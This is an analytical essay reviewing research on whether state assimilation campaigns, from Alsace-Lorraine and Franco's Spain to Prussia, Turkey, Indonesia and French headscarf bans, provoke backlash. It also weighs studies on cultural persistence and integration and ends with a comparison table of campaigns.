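Blanc and Kubo left Alsace-Lorraine out of their study of French schools because it had changed hands. That history makes it an unusually good place to look for a backlash. The border drawn in 1871 divided Lorraine into a part that Germany and then France tried to assimilate, and a part that stayed French throughout. The evidence that assimilation campaigns backfired in Spain, Prussia, Turkey and Indonesia is weaker, and some of them may not have backfired at all.

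### A border through Lorraine

All of Alsace and Lorraine had been French for at least a century when France lost its war with Prussia. The peace treaty gave the new German Empire most of Alsace and the east of Lorraine. Dehdari and Gehring (2019) argue in *The Origins of Common Identity* that pride influenced the border's position more than planning did. Chancellor Bismarck wanted only the German-speaking areas. But General Helmuth von Moltke, whose army had captured Metz, persuaded the emperor that giving the city back would be a national humiliation, so the border moved west to include it. The French negotiator, Adolphe Thiers, kept more land further south by letting the German army hold a victory parade on the Champs-Élysées.

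In Lorraine the border therefore followed neither the old administrative boundaries nor the divide between French and German speakers. Dehdari and Gehring used a form of regression discontinuity with the border as the cut-off, comparing municipalities just east of it with those just west. They found no jump at the border in geography or in a wide range of social and economic measures from before 1871. They also found no sign that people on the two sides had identified differently when they examined the lists of grievances that French communities drew up for Louis XVI in 1789.

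Germany then governed the eastern side until the end of the First World War and tried to make its people German. After regaining it, France tried to make them French again, with policies that Dehdari and Gehring count as repressive until the 1950s. By repression they mean measures such as restrictions on language and political freedom and, at the extreme, the forced re-education of troublesome citizens.

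In de Gaulle's 1969 referendum on the regions, the eastern side supported regional autonomy more. The result hardly changed when Dehdari and Gehring looked only at French-speaking areas, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a German-speaking minority. They found no such gap at the administrative boundary that had existed before 1870. The eastern side also voted yes more often in referendums in 1992 and 2005, had more subscribers to a regional newspaper, and gave more votes to regionalist parties. In surveys, its people said they were more attached to their region and wanted it to make more of the decisions.

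They did not say they were less attached to France. Twitter posts about the French and German football teams during the 2014 World Cup showed no difference in national loyalty either. Both states had tried to replace a regional identity with a national one. France failed to weaken the regional identity but kept these citizens' loyalty.

Dehdari and Gehring think that organisations kept the regional identity strong. Under both German and French rule, people on the eastern side founded parties, associations and newspapers to defend the region, some working in German and some in French. A newspaper with subscribers and staff can outlast the policy that provoked it, while parents must repeat their effort in every generation. Regionalist parties gained ground compared with the western side under both governments, so people were reacting while the pressure lasted. German immigrants in the United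 States, by contrast, mostly tried to blend in during the First World War. The responses may have differed partly because the Lorrainers were a majority in their own towns.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because people who already feel strongly about their region are more likely to start a regional newspaper and to buy it.

### Was it assimilation or war?

In their 2019 abstract, Dehdari and Gehring attributed the stronger identity to "nation-state repression". In the version published in 2022, they referred more broadly to negative experiences of nation-states, "like war, occupation, and repression". The change makes sense, because comparing two sides of a border picks up every difference between them, so it can't separate the effect of a language ban from the effect of changing countries.

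The two sides also had very different experiences of war. In the First World War, men from the eastern side served in the German army while men from villages a few kilometres away served in the French one. Nazi Germany annexed the eastern side again in 1940, expelled many French speakers and conscripted local men. It also invaded and occupied the western side, but did not conscript men there in the same way. These experiences could have led eastern families to distrust both Paris and Berlin even if neither government had interfered with their schools.

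The early gains of regionalist parties suggest that the world wars are not the full explanation, since Germany held no national elections between 1912 and 1919. But those votes may have been a protest against the annexation itself. They are also hard to compare with votes across the border, which were cast for different parties in a different country.

The referendums are imperfect measures of identity too. The 1969 vote was partly a verdict on de Gaulle, and people who had lived under Nazi annexation may have had a special reason to support him. The 1992 and 2005 votes were on European treaties, which people near a frontier might favour because of jobs. This second objection is weaker, because villages on both sides of the old border had similar access to those jobs, and Dehdari and Gehring found no comparable pattern in France's other border départements.

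France also let Alsace and the recovered part of Lorraine keep some of their own laws. The state still pays the clergy there, and public health insurance is more generous than elsewhere. In 1924 the government proposed extending France's secular laws to the area, but it dropped the plan because of large protests. People on the eastern side may therefore want regional power partly to protect these privileges. If so, some of their stronger regional identity comes from the state's concession rather than its pressure.

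Finally, many people who wanted to stay French left after 1871. Dehdari and Gehring found no significant difference in population change at the border, but the kinds of people who left could still have differed between the two sides. Their study is strong evidence that being taken over and pressured to assimilate by two states strengthened a regional identity, but much weaker evidence that assimilation policy would have done so without the wars.

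### Catalan and Basque under Franco

Francisco Franco's dictatorship, which ruled Spain from 1939 to 1975, made Spanish the only official language and the only language of teaching. Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025), in *Bilingual Education and Identity*, describe how Catalan retreated from public life into the home. Most families of Catalan origin still passed it on, though mostly in speech, because their children didn't learn to write it at school. Civic groups and banned parties also kept Catalan identity alive. The Catalan communists, for example, wrote their main underground newspaper entirely in Catalan.

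Catalan was still strong at the end of the nineteenth century, before Franco tried to suppress it. An 1857 law had planned compulsory schools that taught only in Spanish, but the government did not fund enough of them. In the 1880s about 42% of Spanish children were enrolled in primary school, compared with 75% in France. By the time a Spanish government was willing to enforce a ban on Catalan everywhere, the language had a modern literature and had briefly been official in Catalonia. Catalan has declined much further in France, where the state never banned it so harshly but sent children to French-language schools much earlier.

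By the early 1980s, about half of Catalonia's population were native Catalan speakers. Much of the decline was due to migration, because 40% of residents had been born elsewhere, many of them in poorer parts of Spain.

None of this proves a backlash. Survival alone isn't a backlash, and because the ban covered all of Catalonia, researchers have no neighbouring area without a ban for comparison. Support for independence, the most obvious political sign of a backlash, stayed at around 15% to 20% for decades after Franco's death. It rose towards 50% only after 2010, when Spain's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a new charter of self-government that Catalans had approved in a referendum. Caminal and colleagues cite an estimate that the ruling alone added 5 percentage points to support.

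The Basque case looks more like a backlash because it turned violent, but the violence did not rise and fall with the pressure on the language. Franco's government drove Basque out of schools and public life. Some Basques responded by opening their own schools, called *ikastolas*, at first in semi-secrecy. In 1959 young nationalists founded ETA, an armed group that went on to kill more than 800 people, most of them after Franco died, when the Basque Country was regaining its autonomy. Repression may still have been a cause, since ETA's founders had grown up under it. But Franco's police also tortured and executed political opponents, so nobody can say how Basques would have reacted to the language policy alone.

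### Did schooling in Catalan make people more Catalan?

In 1983 Catalonia's restored regional government introduced a law that brought Catalan into all the region's schools, where it gradually became the main language of teaching. The regional parliament passed the law with no votes against. It was officially meant to raise the status of Catalan and make every pupil fluent in both Catalan and Spanish, but it also lets researchers test whether schools can build a regional identity.

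Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013), in *Education, Language and Identity*, concluded that schooling can shape identity. In a 2001 survey, people who had spent more of their schooling under Catalonia's new system felt more Catalan, including those whose parents did not come from Catalonia. On a scale from 1 (only Spanish) to 5 (only Catalan), each year of exposure moved them about 0.06 points towards the Catalan end, or nearly half a point over eight years. If the conclusion is right, a regional government succeeded in using schools to build Catalan identity, as France had tried to do for French identity.

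*Compulsory Language Educational Policies and Identity Formation* (Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues, 2008) compared this reform with one in the Basque Country, which also began in 1983 but let parents choose their children's language of schooling. It too found a significant effect of the compulsory Catalan system.

Caminal and colleagues challenge the finding. A person's exposure to the reform depends only on the year of birth, $b$:

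$$E(b)=\begin{cases}0 & b<1970\\ b-1969 & 1970\le b\le 1976\\ 8 & 1977\le b\le 1982\\ 10 & b\ge 1983\end{cases}$$

Exposure jumps to ten years because a later law lengthened compulsory schooling. In a single survey, a person's year of birth determines both their exposure and their age. Everybody over 31 in 2001 had no exposure and everybody aged 24 or less had at least eight years of it, so the survey can't directly show whether young people felt more Catalan because of their schools or because they were young. To separate the two effects, Clots-Figueras and Masella assumed that identity changes smoothly with age, along a curve with powers of age up to the fourth. When Caminal and colleagues used only age and age squared, the estimated effect of the schools fell from 0.058 to about zero.

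The next analysis used surveys from 2014 to 2020, with 18,081 respondents, in which people born in the same year answered at different ages. Each year of exposure made people about half a percentage point *less* likely to say they felt only Catalan. Ten years of exposure would lower that share by about 5 points, from 38% among people with no exposure to about 33%. Support for independence didn't clearly change.

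The average effect was small, but it differed between language groups. Native Catalan speakers felt no less Catalan after the reform and became slightly more likely to name Catalan as the language they identified with. Among native Spanish speakers, ten years of exposure lowered the share who felt only Catalan by about 9 percentage points, from 15%. They also became less likely to identify with the Catalan language or to support independence. Caminal and colleagues suggest that Spanish-speaking families may have acted to preserve a Spanish identity, much as German-American families had preserved a German one.

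Whether this would be a backlash against the regional government depends on what the reform was meant to do. The law's official aims did not include making people feel only Catalan, so a boy from a Spanish-speaking home who learned Catalan and now feels equally Catalan and Spanish is a success by those aims. In one of their measures, Clots-Figueras and Masella counted feeling equally Catalan and Spanish as a sign of Catalan identity. Caminal and colleagues object that this answer is neutral, and that 95% of their own respondents would count as having a Catalan identity by that measure. Both points are fair, but a fall in the share of people who feel only Catalan could mean that people felt comfortable with two identities, not that they were resisting one. Classroom studies that Caminal and colleagues cite found that pupils came to see Catalan more as a language for everyone and less as the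 mark of one group.

The criticism of the 2001 survey isn't conclusive either. When Caminal and colleagues applied their own choice of respondents and their simpler age curve to that survey, the original result reappeared, at about 0.07 points a year. That calculation included only 1,386 people, and small decisions about method seem to change the answer. The newer surveys are larger and give steadier results, but they come from the years of the independence crisis, when calling oneself "only Catalan" had become a more political statement than it was in 2001. The reform probably taught many Spanish speakers Catalan, but it is unclear whether it made them feel more Catalan.

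### Germanisation in Prussia

Prussia, the largest state of the German Empire, had a large Polish-speaking minority in its eastern provinces. In the 1870s Bismarck's government took school inspection away from the Catholic clergy and banned Polish as a language of instruction. A law of 1886 let the central government choose the teachers in the eastern provinces of West Prussia and Posen. Many Poles resisted openly, and in 1906 and 1907 tens of thousands of Polish pupils went on strike against religious lessons in German.

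It is less certain whether the campaign backfired in the statistical sense. *Nation Building* (Cinnirella and Schueler, 2016) compares 199 constituencies at six elections between 1887 and 1912, using the central government's share of school spending as a measure of its control over the schools. This share rose on average from 10% to 41%, and the three parties loyal to the government did better where it rose faster. The paper's estimates imply that the whole increase would have added about 6 to 9 percentage points to those parties' vote, although their share fell from 49% to 33% over the period for other reasons. Spending on teachers was also followed by more nationalist votes fifteen years later, when the pupils were old enough to vote.

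According to the 2016 paper, the spending won over non-German speakers and Catholics in particular, which is the opposite of a backlash. Yet Caminal and colleagues cite the published article (Cinnirella and Schueler 2018) as evidence that the policy backfired and strengthened the Polish minority's identity. That article's abstract mentions only the overall rise in nationalist votes. The Prussian case is therefore a shaky example of backlash, though researchers often list it beside the German-American one.

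The 2016 paper contains one hint of resistance. Prussians regarded voting as a citizen's duty, and more central spending was associated with higher turnout in general but slightly lower turnout where most pupils did not speak German. However, the data are for constituencies rather than individual voters, so they can't show who was responding. If the nationalist vote rose in a mostly Polish constituency, Poles may have changed their minds, or the local Germans may have united against them.

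### Secular schools in Turkey and Indonesia

Two other governments used schools to weaken religion's hold on a Muslim majority. In 1924 the new Turkish Republic put all schools under its education ministry and closed the *medreses*, the traditional Islamic schools. Over the next fifteen years it removed religious lessons from the ordinary curriculum. The economist Seyhun Orcan Sakalli studied these reforms in *Secularization and Religious Backlash* (2019), and Fouka counts the result as a backlash.

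The most religious districts also tended to be poor and rural, which makes such a case hard to interpret. If fewer of their children went to the new schools, the parents may have objected to secular lessons, or the nearest school may have been too far away. Later events are ambiguous too. Turkey brought back some religious teaching around 1950, after it had begun to hold competitive elections, and state schools for training preachers later grew into a large alternative system. Their growth would be a backlash if secular schooling had made people more religious, but it could also be that many people had never changed and could now choose openly.

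In the 1970s, Indonesia's government used money from an oil boom to build more than 61,000 primary schools. They taught the national language and a state ideology meant to unite the country's many ethnic and religious groups. Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx found in *Religion, Education, and the State* (2020) that new Islamic schools, which relied on local contributions, opened in the same areas in response. The state schools drew pupils away from Islamic primary schools, but more children now finished primary school and wanted to continue. Many of them went on to Islamic secondary schools, so religious education grew overall.

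This resembles the "turning out" that Carvalho and colleagues describe, but it also suggests that backlash can arise without anger. By teaching more children to read, the government increased demand for Islamic schools. The campaign failed only partly, however, because Islamic schools also taught the national language and ordinary subjects. A girl who went from a state primary school to an Islamic secondary school could become both more devout and more Indonesian.

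### Headscarves in French schools

France has twice restricted Islamic headscarves in its state schools. In 1994 the education minister sent head teachers a circular asking them to ban "ostentatious" religious signs. It did not have the force of law, so its effect depended largely on each school, and courts overturned some of the exclusions that followed. In 2004 parliament banned conspicuous religious signs in all state schools. The law also applied to large crosses and Jewish skullcaps, but the public debate was mainly about Muslim girls.

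*Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (Abdelgadir and Fouka, 2020) uses difference-in-differences to study France's 2004 ban on headscarves in public schools, comparing women young enough to be at school that year with slightly older women, among both Muslims and non-Muslims. The ban lowered the share of Muslim girls who completed secondary school and affected their later work and family lives. The Muslim women exposed to it also reported more discrimination at school. Their religious identity grew stronger, which is a backlash, but so did their identification with France. The Lorrainers similarly became more attached to their region without rejecting the nation.

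In *Behind the Veil* (2019), Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete reached a much more favourable conclusion about the 1994 circular. They found that girls from Muslim families did better at school after it was issued and narrowed the gap with other girls. They measured education, so their result doesn't show whether the girls became less religious or felt more French.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. A circular that left room for negotiation may have helped girls who wore the headscarf mainly because of family or neighbours, since they could now take it off and blame the school. By 2004 many of those girls would already have been going to school without it. Those who still wore it were probably more committed, and the law left them with a harder choice. The model of cultural transmission similarly predicts that moderate pressure can work on families that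 extreme pressure would provoke.

The studies also use different baselines. Suppose that 60% of Muslim girls completed secondary school before the circular, 68% after it and 65% after the law, while nothing changed for other girls. A study of the circular would report a gain of 8 points, and a study of the law would report a loss of 3. Both would be right, and the rate for Muslim girls would still be 5 points higher than before either measure. But if some of the gain in the 1990s was temporary and due to something else, the later study would wrongly attribute some of the decline to the law when it would have happened anyway.

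Only a small minority of Muslim girls wore a headscarf at school, so both studies' findings also need an explanation of how a headscarf rule could change the average for all Muslim girls. The law could plausibly have done so through stigma. A long national argument about whether Islam belongs in the classroom could discourage a girl who had never covered her hair, and the increase in reported discrimination supports this. A broad improvement after the circular is harder to attribute to the rule, because girls whose parents had immigrated from North Africa may have been catching up in the 1990s for other reasons, such as having parents who had lived in France for longer. Comparing them with Muslim boys is a partial check, since the boys went to the same schools and the circular did not affect what they wore, but girls may have been catching up faster than boys anyway.

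## Do cultures persist, or do groups integrate over time?

Girls from North African families may have been catching up in French schools regardless of what the ministry decided about headscarves, and other minorities have integrated without any law requiring it. Yet researchers have also found attitudes that outlasted wars, revolutions and mass deportation. An attempt to engineer convergence could fail without provoking anyone if cultures persist on their own, and it may add little except the risk of a backlash if they are already converging.

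### Attitudes that outlived the people who first held them

The best-known study of persistence is about a prejudice, not a minority's identity. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and some towns murdered their Jewish inhabitants. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares 325 towns and cities where Jews had lived before the plague to test whether those that committed the murders were more antisemitic almost 600 years later.

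Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in the towns with a plague-era massacre, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. On a composite of six measures of antisemitism, these towns scored 0.25 to 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, which is a modest difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen town with a massacre will score higher than a randomly chosen town without one about 58% of the time.

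Some of these places had almost no Jews for centuries, so people probably learned the prejudice from one another rather than from experience. Voigtländer and Voth note that most of the towns were small and that few outsiders settled or married there. Festivals and church carvings also reminded people of the old accusations. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968. In the model of cultural transmission, $m$ is close to one in such a town, meaning that nearly everyone a child might copy holds the attitude, so it survives even if parents make no effort to teach it.

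Antisemitism faded in cities where outsiders came and went. In the cities of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance in northern Germany, a massacre of Jews in 1349 did not predict antisemitism in the 1920s. The link was also weaker in southern trading cities and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

For most of those six centuries, however, few people in authority tried to remove the prejudice, and some encouraged it. The study is therefore much better evidence of how long an attitude can last when left alone than of how well it withstands pressure.

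China's Communists took the rural elite's land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they closed schools and persecuted families with the wrong class background. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, found that the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. According to the paper's first version, *Persistence through Revolutions*, the Communist and Cultural Revolutions made people more alike economically and culturally in the short run. But the elite's grandchildren are more individualistic, more favourable to markets and less troubled by inequality than other people.

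Alesina and colleagues think families passed on values along with knowledge and useful connections, but the evidence is stronger for status than for values. Well-off people in many countries like markets, so the grandchildren may have acquired their pro-market views with their incomes instead of inheriting them.

The case of the Crimean Tatars is closer to the subject of backlash because it concerns a minority's identity. In May 1944 the Soviet authorities deported the Tatars, a Muslim people, to Central Asia, and many died on the journey or of hunger and disease afterwards. Lupu and Peisakhin (2017), in *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, surveyed several generations of Tatar families who had returned to Crimea. All the families had been deported, but some lost more relatives than others, largely by chance. Descendants of those who suffered most identified more strongly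 as Tatars, were more hostile to Russia and took a larger part in politics. Lupu attributes at least some of young Tatars' anti-Russian feeling to what happened to their families more than 70 years earlier.

Harsher treatment was therefore associated with a stronger identity two generations later. But the study compares Tatars who suffered more with Tatars who suffered less, so it can't show how they would have felt if the Soviet Union had left them in Crimea. The survey also took place in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, which gave Tatars a new reason to remember the 1944 deportation.

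### Stable climates and tradition

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tried to explain why some groups hold on to tradition more than others. Their idea is that old customs contain useful information only if the world stays roughly as it was when people developed them. A simplified version takes one line of algebra. Suppose the right custom is worth $B$, working it out for oneself costs $c$, and conditions change between one generation and the next with probability $\Delta$, which makes the old custom useless. Someone who copies her parents gains $(1-\Delta)B$ on average, while someone who works it out gains $B-c$. Copying is better when

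$$\Delta < \frac{c}{B}$$

Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next between 500 and 1900 in the places where each group's ancestors lived. Groups whose ancestors had an unstable climate now attach less importance to tradition in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Among descendants of immigrants to the United States and among Indigenous peoples in North America, those with ancestors from stable climates were also more likely to have kept their ancestral language.

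If this is right, some groups will be harder to assimilate than others whatever methods a government chooses. But the evidence for the finding has weakened. A replication by Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), also titled *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found several major inconsistencies between the article's description of its calculations and the computer code. A published correction dealt with some of them. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text, they found "a more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition.

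### How reliable are the persistence studies?

The economist Morgan Kelly raises an objection that applies to almost any study comparing places now with the same places long ago. Neighbouring towns resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred of them don't provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence. The usual statistical tests either treat the towns as independent or correct too little for their resemblance.

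*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) uses invented data to demonstrate the problem. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town two random numbers, one for its history and one for its present. Nearby towns got similar numbers, but the two sets of numbers were unrelated. A standard test should find a link between them by mistake about 5% of the time, but it did so in about 38% of the simulations. By their figures, the 250 towns contained about as much information as 12 unrelated ones would have.

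Conley and Kelly then re-examined one main result from each of 30 published studies. Most of the original studies had put the odds of getting such a result by chance at one in a thousand or less. After Conley and Kelly allowed for broad geographical trends and the similarity of neighbours, only two of the 30 results passed the usual 5% threshold. The studies by Voigtländer and Voth and by Giuliano and Nunn narrowly missed it, at 7% each. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly had already found that simple controls for geography typically cut the size of such effects by more than half.

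A result at 7% is still some evidence, and Conley and Kelly insist that they have not disproved any particular study. They write that history may matter as much as its enthusiasts claim or as little as most historians suspect. Their criticism also applies less to the work on Crimean Tatars, which compares families instead of towns.

Voigtländer and Voth's main defence against this kind of doubt is that they also compared each town that had a massacre with nearby towns that didn't. Broad regional differences can't explain a gap between neighbours, and this matched comparison gave one of their largest estimates. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, see the gap between neighbours as a weakness. People from neighbouring towns met at markets, looked for work in each other's towns and married each other. If antisemitism was part of the local culture, it should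 have spread between towns, which makes sharp differences between neighbours hard to explain.

Guinnane and Hoffman think politics explains the massacres better. In Regensburg the mayor, the council and the leading citizens united in 1349 to protect the Jews, whose taxes the city wanted, and drove off the attackers. In Strasbourg the city's leaders also tried to protect them, but the butchers' guild, the bishop and the local nobles opposed the leaders and won. A massacre might therefore be better evidence of divided authority than of how much people hated Jews.

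Authority was especially divided in the area that became modern Bavaria, which was also where the Nazi Party began. In 1928 the party averaged 8.8% of the vote in the Bavarian towns in the data and 2.3% in the other towns. Guinnane and Hoffman argue that this coincidence produced the link between massacres and Nazi votes. In their *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, Voigtländer and Voth recalculated their results without Bavaria.

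| Difference in towns with a massacre in 1348–50 | All towns | Without Bavaria |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack on Jews in the 1920s | 6.1 points higher | 4.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Nazi vote in 1928 | 1.4 points higher | 0.7 points higher (not significant) |
| Far-right vote in 1924 | 1.5 points higher (not significant) | 1.3 points higher (not significant) |
| Chance of damage to a synagogue in 1938 | 12.4 points higher | 13.5 points higher |

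They call the two sets of results nearly identical, and add that leaving out more than 70 towns is bound to make estimates less certain. The first claim is fair for the synagogue attacks, but the effect on the Nazi vote fell by half. Guinnane and Hoffman discount the synagogue results anyway, because the government and the Nazi Party organised the attacks. They also found that a liberal party with strong Jewish support did about 1 point better in 1924 in towns with a medieval massacre, which is odd if the massacres measure lasting hatred of Jews.

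A third critic, Joseph Francis, used large language models to reread the historical sources and changed about 8% of the classifications. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, reply that most of their results hold with his classifications, including the composite measure and the comparison of nearby towns. These exchanges leave a good case that some towns stayed more antisemitic than others for a long time, but the evidence that the difference began in the fourteenth century and lasted 600 years is weaker than the original figures suggested.

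### Integration without bans

The largest body of evidence on integration comes from the United States, where about 30 million Europeans arrived between 1850 and the First World War. In *Do Immigrants Assimilate More Slowly Today Than in the Past?* (2020), the economists Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson used millions of census records and modern Californian birth certificates to study what immigrants named their children. Parents chose less foreign names the longer they had been in the country. After 20 years they had closed about half of the gap with parents born in the United States. The pace was about the same in the historical and modern records, although Americans often suppose that today's immigrants assimilate more slowly. Immigrants from poorer countries initially gave their children more foreign names but changed faster.

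Nobody required these parents to call a son William, but in an earlier paper the same three economists found that sons with more foreign names than their brothers got less schooling, earned less and were more often unemployed. Some of the change in names was therefore a response to discrimination, as it was for the German parents who dropped German names in 1917.

Government also played a part in integration. States began to make schooling compulsory in the mid-nineteenth century, even though most American children already went to school. In *Nation-Building through Compulsory Schooling during the Age of Mass Migration* (2019), Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found that states did so earlier if they had more immigrants from European countries without compulsory schooling. They conclude that legislators wanted to teach those immigrants' children American civic values. This is engineered convergence,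 by a milder method than a language ban. But the study doesn't test whether the lessons worked, so it doesn't show how much of the later integration was due to schools.

The majority can also change its mind about who belongs. Between 1915 and 1930, about 1.5 million Black Americans moved from the South to northern cities. *From Immigrants to Americans* (Fouka, Mazumder and Tabellini, 2022) studies how this affected European immigrants. Black migrants tended to go where people from their own state had already settled, and the paper uses this pattern to predict which cities would receive more of them for reasons unrelated to the local economy. In those cities, European immigrants tried harder to assimilate, and more of them succeeded, as measured by citizenship and marriage to native-born Americans.

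Fouka and her co-authors explain this by a change in whom white Americans saw as outsiders. Italians and Poles had seemed foreign compared with people of English descent, but seemed less so once white residents were worried about Black newcomers. Southern and eastern Europeans made the greatest effort to fit in, but northern and western Europeans, who were culturally closer to the majority, gained more acceptance. Because this integration depended on excluding another group, it is a poor model for bringing everyone together.

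### Programmes that mix people

Some governments have tried to build a common identity by making people from different groups live together, without banning any cultural practices. Nigeria set up its National Youth Service Corps in 1973, three years after a civil war fought partly along ethnic lines. University graduates must serve for a year, and the programme often posts them to a state far from home. The economist Oyebola Okunogbe compared graduates who had served in another ethnic group's region with those who had served in their own. Years later, those who had served in another group's region were prouder of Nigeria and more willing to live outside their home region.

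Spain's military draft created a similar natural experiment. A lottery decided where conscripts served, sending some to other regions and keeping others near home. Julio Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues surveyed these men decades later for *Intergroup Contact and Nation Building* (2021). Men who had served in another region felt more warmly towards its people. Among men from regions with strong nationalist movements of their own, such as Catalonia and the Basque Country, serving elsewhere also increased identification with Spain, even though the Spanish state had banned their languages.

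Both programmes posted people randomly or nearly randomly, so they are better evidence than most comparisons of mixed and segregated neighbourhoods. But they covered a narrow range of people, since Nigerian graduates are an educated minority and Spanish conscripts were all young men. Neither study shows that anyone gave up a language or a religion. People added a national loyalty to their existing one, so these are cases of integration rather than assimilation.

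Contact between ethnic groups can lead to backlash as well as convergence. In the 1980s Indonesia's government moved about two million people from its crowded inner islands to hundreds of new settlements. Samuel Bazzi and colleagues found in *Unity in Diversity?* (2019) that settlements with many small ethnic groups became more integrated. More families spoke the national language at home, married across ethnic lines and gave their children names that did not mark their ethnicity. In settlements with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own group.

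### Are the world's values converging?

Newcomers to a country share schools, employers and a language of government with the majority, while people in different countries share far less. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024) compares 76 countries using World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022. On average, the countries' values moved further apart. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, such as whether people accept homosexuality or divorce, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest. Australians, for example, became less likely to say that children should learn obedience, while Pakistanis became more likely to say so. Neighbouring countries grew more alike, so the world seems to be dividing into regions with distinct values.

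Countries can diverge even when they move in the same direction. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 40% to 80% in one country and from 30% to 45% in another. Both have become more accepting, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 35. The first country can't go much further, so the gap will eventually shrink if the second keeps rising. We can't tell from forty years of surveys whether a split will last or whether some countries just began the same change earlier. Forty years is also short compared with the centuries of moral convergence that Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind.

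Older work suggests that cultures change but keep some of their differences. In a 2000 study of 65 societies, Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker found that economic development had tended to make people more secular, tolerant and trusting. But historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian societies still differed in ways that their incomes did not explain.

Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica found little convergence even within the United States. In *Coming Apart?* (2023), they measured the cultural distance between two groups by how well a computer could guess a person's group from what they watched, bought or believed. Most of these distances hardly changed over several decades, but liberals and conservatives moved further apart in their social attitudes.

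Satellite television, cheap flights and the internet all spread during the years Jackson and Medvedev studied. Exposure to the same films and websites evidently wasn't enough to bring values together, which is a reason to doubt that shared technology makes cultures alike by default. Nobody knows, though, how far values would have diverged without that exposure. The surveys also don't show whether people in Pakistan were reacting against Western values or changing for reasons of their own, so the divergence isn't evidence of backlash.

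### Names change faster than convictions

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Immigrants' names, languages and marriages are visible and affect how employers and neighbours treat a family. The persistence studies mostly concern attitudes that people can keep while fitting in. Fernández and Fogli (2009), whom Voigtländer and Voth cite, found that American-born women tended to have more children if their parents came from a high-fertility country. A woman with an English name who spoke only English could still have Italian views on family size.

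In *Culture: Persistence and Evolution* (2019), Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli followed the attitudes of European immigrants' descendants in the United States to the fourth generation. Views on cooperation, premarital sex and children's independence approached the American average fairly quickly, while deep religious convictions, some moral and family values, and political orientation moved very slowly. Overall, they found much less persistence than studies that stop at the immigrants' children.

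Time matters as much as the choice of trait. If a difference halves in every generation, only about one part in 17 million remains after the 24 or so generations between the Black Death and the Nazis. Each generation must keep about 91% of the difference for even a tenth to survive that long. An isolated town could plausibly do that because its children met few people who thought differently, whereas a Polish family in Chicago could not avoid such people. This explanation fits the evidence from Hanseatic cities, where trade brought strangers and the old prejudice disappeared.

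Researchers also use "persistence" to mean that ancestry still predicts differences between groups, which can be true even when the groups are integrating rapidly. Suppose the customs of two immigrant groups start 60 and 40 points away from the majority's. A generation later the distances are 30 and 20, and a generation after that they are 15 and 10. Looking at the same families, a researcher who studies persistence will find that ancestry still predicts which group is further from the majority, while one who studies integration will find that both groups have closed three quarters of the gap.

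Finally, surveys of a minority usually miss the people who have left it. The Pew Research Center reported in 2017 that 97% of Hispanic immigrants to the United States called themselves Hispanic or Latino, compared with 92% of their children, 77% of their grandchildren and half of later generations. A survey of self-described Hispanics would therefore miss half of those later generations. Lupu and Peisakhin's survey has the same limitation, because Tatars who had married Russians or Uzbeks and stopped thinking of themselves as Tatar were unlikely to return to Crimea and take part.

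Selection can bias studies of integration in the other direction. At least a quarter of the Europeans who came to the United States before the First World War went home, and those who stayed were probably more willing to become American. Comparing the names of siblings reduces this problem because they have the same parents, but it leaves out families who went home before they had a second child.

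A campaign to change language and names therefore targets things that often change anyway when people live and work among the majority. Religious and moral convictions change most slowly, and a campaign to speed up that change may get little help from schools or employers that have already made people outwardly alike.

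## What separates the campaigns that worked from those that backfired?

Governments have used much the same methods with opposite results. Schools in France and in Sweden's Tornedalen both replaced a local language with the national one. The French schools brought villagers' speech closer to that of Paris, while former pupils of the Tornedalen schools gave their children slightly less Swedish names. The table compares the main campaigns, but its entries for reward, enforcement and organisation are rough judgements because the studies don't measure them on a common scale.

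| Campaign | Means | Reward for assimilating | Enforcement | Minority's organisation | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bans, Ohio and Indiana, 1919–23 | Ban on German in elementary schools | Nothing new | Brief; Sunday schools exempt | Strong churches and schools | Names, marriages, volunteering | Backlash among sons of two German parents |
| English-only laws, United States | Schooling in English | Better jobs | Uncertain | Mostly weaker | Literacy, earnings, citizenship | Little change |
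| Off-reservation schools, United States, from 1879 | Removal of children | Low | Very strict | Weak at first | English, names, marriages | Pupils assimilated; their sons may have turned back |
| Residential schools, Canada, until 1996 | Removal of children | Some jobs | Very strict | Weak until the 1960s | Language, work, residence | Pupils assimilated; their children liked school less |
| Primary schools, France, from 1833 | Schooling in French | High and rising | Attendance optional until 1882 | Weak, except some clergy | Everyday words | Speech closer to French |
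| Primary schools, Tornedalen, from 1889 | Schooling in Swedish | Unclear | Parishes could decline | Weak | Names | Small backlash among pupils |
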